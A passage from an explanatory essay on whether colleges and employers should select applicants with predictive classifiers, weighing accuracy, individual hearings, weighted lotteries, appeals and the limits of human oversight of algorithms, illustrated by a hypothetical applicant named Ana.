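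| Some outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did much worse than its maker had claimed | Nobody can foresee in September who will have a crisis in February |
| Error rates differ between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after criticism of a similar one for racial bias | It may wrongly refuse more women than men |
| People can't contest the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Nobody hears about the bankruptcy |
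| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys gave patients less reason to protect their own | Applicants stop admitting that they left a course |

More than half of the 56 combinations of system and objection rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which the paper attributes partly to developers' secrecy. For HireVue, the only hiring system among the eight, it offers concrete evidence for three objections and partial evidence for four. Several of the objections also apply to tutors, who can value the wrong outcome and can't foresee later events either. The objections therefore don't show that a college would do better without software.

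The main practical proposal in *Against Predictive Optimization* is to shift the burden of proof. Critics have usually had to show that a system does harm. Under the proposal, developers and the institutions that use their systems would first have to show that it doesn't. This is reasonable, since the college has the records and Ana doesn't. But the paper's reason is that power over people always needs justifying, and that applies equally to a college that selects by interview. The paper also accepts that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

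### Why a fair algorithm may not be enough

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that researchers have been studying the wrong thing. We can learn little about what happens to people from an algorithm's statistical properties, because outcomes depend on the whole institution around it. Journalists made COMPAS notorious by reporting that its false alarms were nearly twice as common among Black defendants as among white ones. Narayanan argues that even if they had found no difference, we would still have to ask whether a state may lock people up for crimes they haven't committed. Narayanan also co-wrote the two works above, so the three are not independent.

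Narayanan finds the same problem in hiring. Companies that sell screening software advertise audits for bias, but he knew of none that had let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf or glasses to an applicant's video, one tool gave the same performance a much higher score. Narayanan thinks such software demeans applicants even if it treats every group alike, because they have to work out which tricks will raise their scores. Employers mostly use it for low-paid jobs in places like shops and call centres. Fairness measures can't detect that pattern because each covers only one system.

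His scepticism about whether hiring tools work at all now looks too broad, since the tools in Hoffman's and Avery's studies had predictive value. But the argument about institutions doesn't depend on the tools being useless.

A college that considers the whole institution might also spend its money differently. Narayanan cites Juan Carlos Perdomo's finding that, under certain conditions, spending on wider access does more good than spending on better predictions. Suppose 60 people apply for 30 places and half of them would finish. Using a classifier with a validity of 0.42, a good figure for any selection method, the college would admit about 19 finishers, compared with 15 by lottery. If the software costs as much as ten extra places, the college could instead draw lots for 40 places and expect 20 finishers, and Ana would have a two-in-three chance of a place.

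A college could also use its data to estimate how much extra teaching would help each student, rather than how likely each is to drop out. One student may be likely to drop out because she is struggling and another because he plans to start a company, but only the first would gain much from the teaching. Narayanan recommends estimating what a decision would change for each person, and points to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) as an overview of how to do it. This would bring the college closer to its purpose, but the college would still be estimating the effect on Ana from the effect on others.

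### The case for keeping the classifier

A less accurate selection procedure wrongly refuses more people. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 5,000 jobs, and half of the applicants would do the job well. Given the average correlations that Kuncel and colleagues found, and assuming normal distributions, a formula would turn away about 1,780 good applicants and human judgement about 2,050. Choosing human judgement therefore means refusing about 270 more people who deserved a job. Nobody can identify them, but they are individuals too, each with a particular case. A defender of individual justice who dismissed them as a statistic would be doing what Ana accuses the college of doing.

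Human discretion also harms people who never learn what happened. A tutor can mark Ana down for her accent and record only that she seemed unsuited to the course. Even judges with years of training disagree with one another about the same case and with their own earlier decisions about similar ones. A classifier's errors are at least in one place, where an auditor can count them. Its developers also have to say what they want to predict. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes housing authorities that put veterans ahead of families struggling to pay rent, without explaining how this served the purpose of the programme. The authorities would have had to make that choice openly if they had been required to write down a target.

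Reading applications also takes time. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 applications take about 3,300 hours to read, or nearly five weeks for twenty people working 35 hours a week. The readers would be more tired and less consistent by the end.

This is a strong case, but it doesn't settle whether people should be refused unheard. At 25 dollars an hour, those 3,300 hours cost a little over eight dollars per applicant, and many applicants will have spent more than 20 minutes on the form. The 270 people have a different complaint from Ana's, because somebody considered them and made a mistake. Many people would accept some extra mistakes in return for a hearing, though surely not an unlimited number. A college can avoid much of the trade-off by having tutors gather and rate the facts, then combining the ratings by formula.

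### Five alternatives

The table compares ways a college could handle 10,000 applications for 3,000 places. It assumes 20 minutes for each file and an hour for each appeal.

| Alternative | What it does for Ana | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria, no prediction | She knows what counts before she applies | Little, once the college has agreed on them | The categories are crude, and an unforeseen case still has no place in them |
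| Minimum standard, then a lottery | She gets an equal chance if she meets the standard | Some stronger applicants lose to weaker ones | Nobody considers her reasons |
| A classifier that may admit but not refuse | A person reads her file | About 2,700 hours if it admits 2,000 people | Few places remain for everyone else |
| Human review that can hear new reasons | A reviewer can take account of the bankruptcy | 3,300 hours, or about 330 if only one applicant in ten gives a reason | Reviewers may defer to the score or favour people like themselves |
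| Appeal after refusal | She can correct a misleading answer | 350 hours if one in 20 of those refused appeals | The places may have gone, and confident people appeal more |

**Published criteria.** When Covid vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave them out by category, such as health workers and older age groups, instead of ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. *Against Predictive Optimization* praises this because people could understand the order, argue about it and plan around it. Using categories also let the authorities act on reasons other than risk, such as what health workers had done for others.

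Criteria can include exceptions too. Many American states limit how much car insurers can penalize customers for the effects of events like the death of a spouse. A college could likewise decide not to count courses that closed. That would help Ana, but only if someone had thought of the exception beforehand.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) gives the fullest defence of lotteries. It builds on the philosopher John Broome's notion of a claim, which is a reason why fairness requires giving something to a particular person. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, they should have equal chances of getting it. If one patient's claim is very slightly weaker, it seems wrong for their chance to drop from a half to nothing. Broome therefore proposes a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better odds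 but still gives those with weaker claims a chance.

In one version, an applicant's chance of winning the next place is

w = c / C,

where c is the strength of her claim and C is the total for everyone still in the draw. If three people have claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their chances of a single place are 50, 30 and 20 per cent. With two places, the college removes the first winner and draws again, which gives the middle applicant a 67.5 per cent chance overall.

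In a full lottery, a hopeless applicant would occasionally win a place over an outstanding one. Jain and colleagues therefore also consider drawing lots only near the cut-off. With 30 places and 60 applicants, a college could admit the top 15 and draw lots among the next 30 for the other 15 places.

In a test on Swiss records, a hypothetical agency could help a quarter of unemployed people and wanted to reach those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When it selected the people with the highest predicted risk, about 63.3 per cent of them were in that group. Allocating half of the help by lot near the cut-off lowered that figure by only about 0.8 percentage points. Selectors therefore gain very little accuracy by insisting on a strict ranking in that range.

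The researchers found in simulations that the lotteries also reduced repeated exclusion. They don't think human inconsistency can do this, because prejudice concentrates rejections on the same people.

A lottery weighted by the classifier's scores would do less for Ana. If the strength of her claim is really 0.70 and the college estimates it at 0.30, she gets fewer than half the tickets she should have. If she ranks below 45th out of 60, the partial lottery gives her none. An equal draw among everyone who meets a published minimum would avoid that mistake, but no one would consider what she had to say in either case.

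Letting a classifier admit applicants but not refuse them works well where there is no limit on numbers, as with a certificate that anyone can earn. When 10,000 people apply for 3,000 places, it only partly protects applicants from the classifier, because each person it admits leaves one fewer place for the rest. If it admits 2,000 people, the other 8,000 compete for 1,000 places, and their chance of success falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. A tutor may make the decision to turn Ana down, but only after the classifier has filled most of the places.

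An appeal helps only applicants who know what to dispute. *Against Predictive Optimization* holds that they need an explanation, access to the data about them, and a working way to correct mistakes. Providing these takes staff time and reduces the savings that made automation attractive, which may be why none of the eight systems the paper examined seemed to do so adequately. A college would also have to hold some places open, because an applicant could win her appeal after the course had filled.

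### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Both review and appeal depend on people correcting the software, and there are reasons to doubt that they will. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as European law does. Green reviewed research on how people use such systems and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may even do harm by making a bad system look safe and leaving a junior official to take the blame.

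Evidence from hiring shows that the managers who overruled a hiring test trusted their own judgment too much, while the people who screened résumés with a biased model trusted the model too much. Telling all reviewers to overrule the machine more often, or less often, would therefore not solve the problem everywhere.

Some reviewers improve on the software. Narayanan cites a 2023 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which 10 per cent of judges made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they used information it didn't have. In other research he describes, judges often overrode risk scores for moral reasons, such as a young defendant's lesser culpability. It would be a mistake to count those decisions as errors whenever the defendant reoffended, because the judges weren't only trying to predict reoffending.

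The 10 per cent matter for Ana because her reviewer would also know about the bankruptcy, which the classifier did not take into account. That gives the tutor something specific to correct, whereas a tutor who sees only the form and the 0.30 has little to add and, on the evidence, will often make the decision worse. This suggests asking reviewers whether the applicant has given a reason that the score leaves out, instead of whether the score feels right.

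A college could test whether its reviewers notice good, unusual explanations by putting 50 invented files that contain them among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers noticed. It would need to make sure that no invented applicant received a place. Green proposes a similar check for governments. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would have to approve the plan before the agency could proceed.

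Software might help colleges listen to applicants. Narayanan imagines a "street-level algorithm" that would explain its decisions, correct wrong data when someone sends proof, and pass unfamiliar cases to a person. In 2025 he thought such a system was not close. Language models can now hold much of that conversation, so a college could have one ask all 10,000 applicants whether their answers need explaining, and send 1,000 of the files to tutors. This is risky because the model would decide who gets a human hearing, so the college would need to check some of the other 9,000 files by hand.

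### Where the case is stronger and weaker

How much justification a college or employer owes depends on the selection. *Against Predictive Optimization* argues that public bodies owe more justification than private firms, and that more is needed when the consequences are severe or people have nowhere else to go. It also argues that decisions that impose a burden, such as detention, need more justification than those that offer an opportunity. Most selection decisions offer opportunities, so by that last criterion they need less justification than Loomis's sentence did.

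The case for giving up the classifier, or at least for guaranteeing a hearing, is strong when a region has only one nursing course and applicants can try only once. One employer can dominate a town in the same way. A private company can dominate admissions even if American applicants have dozens of colleges to choose from, because those colleges may all want scores from its test. The case is stronger still when the place is a reward for past work, as with the dissertation scholarship, because the committee has nothing to predict.

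The case for reconsidering machine learning is much weaker for a supermarket filling 40 temporary jobs in December from 3,000 applications. The jobs are short, other shops are hiring, and the manager mainly needs people who will turn up. Spending twenty minutes on each application would take 1,000 hours, or 25 hours per job. A short list of published requirements and a lottery might serve nearly as well as a classifier, but using the classifier would do little wrong to anyone unless the other shops all used the same one.

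Ana's course falls between these. Losing a year matters, but she can apply again. Her answer about leaving a course will be the same next year, though, so reapplying will help only if the college has changed the form or assigned someone to ask her about it.
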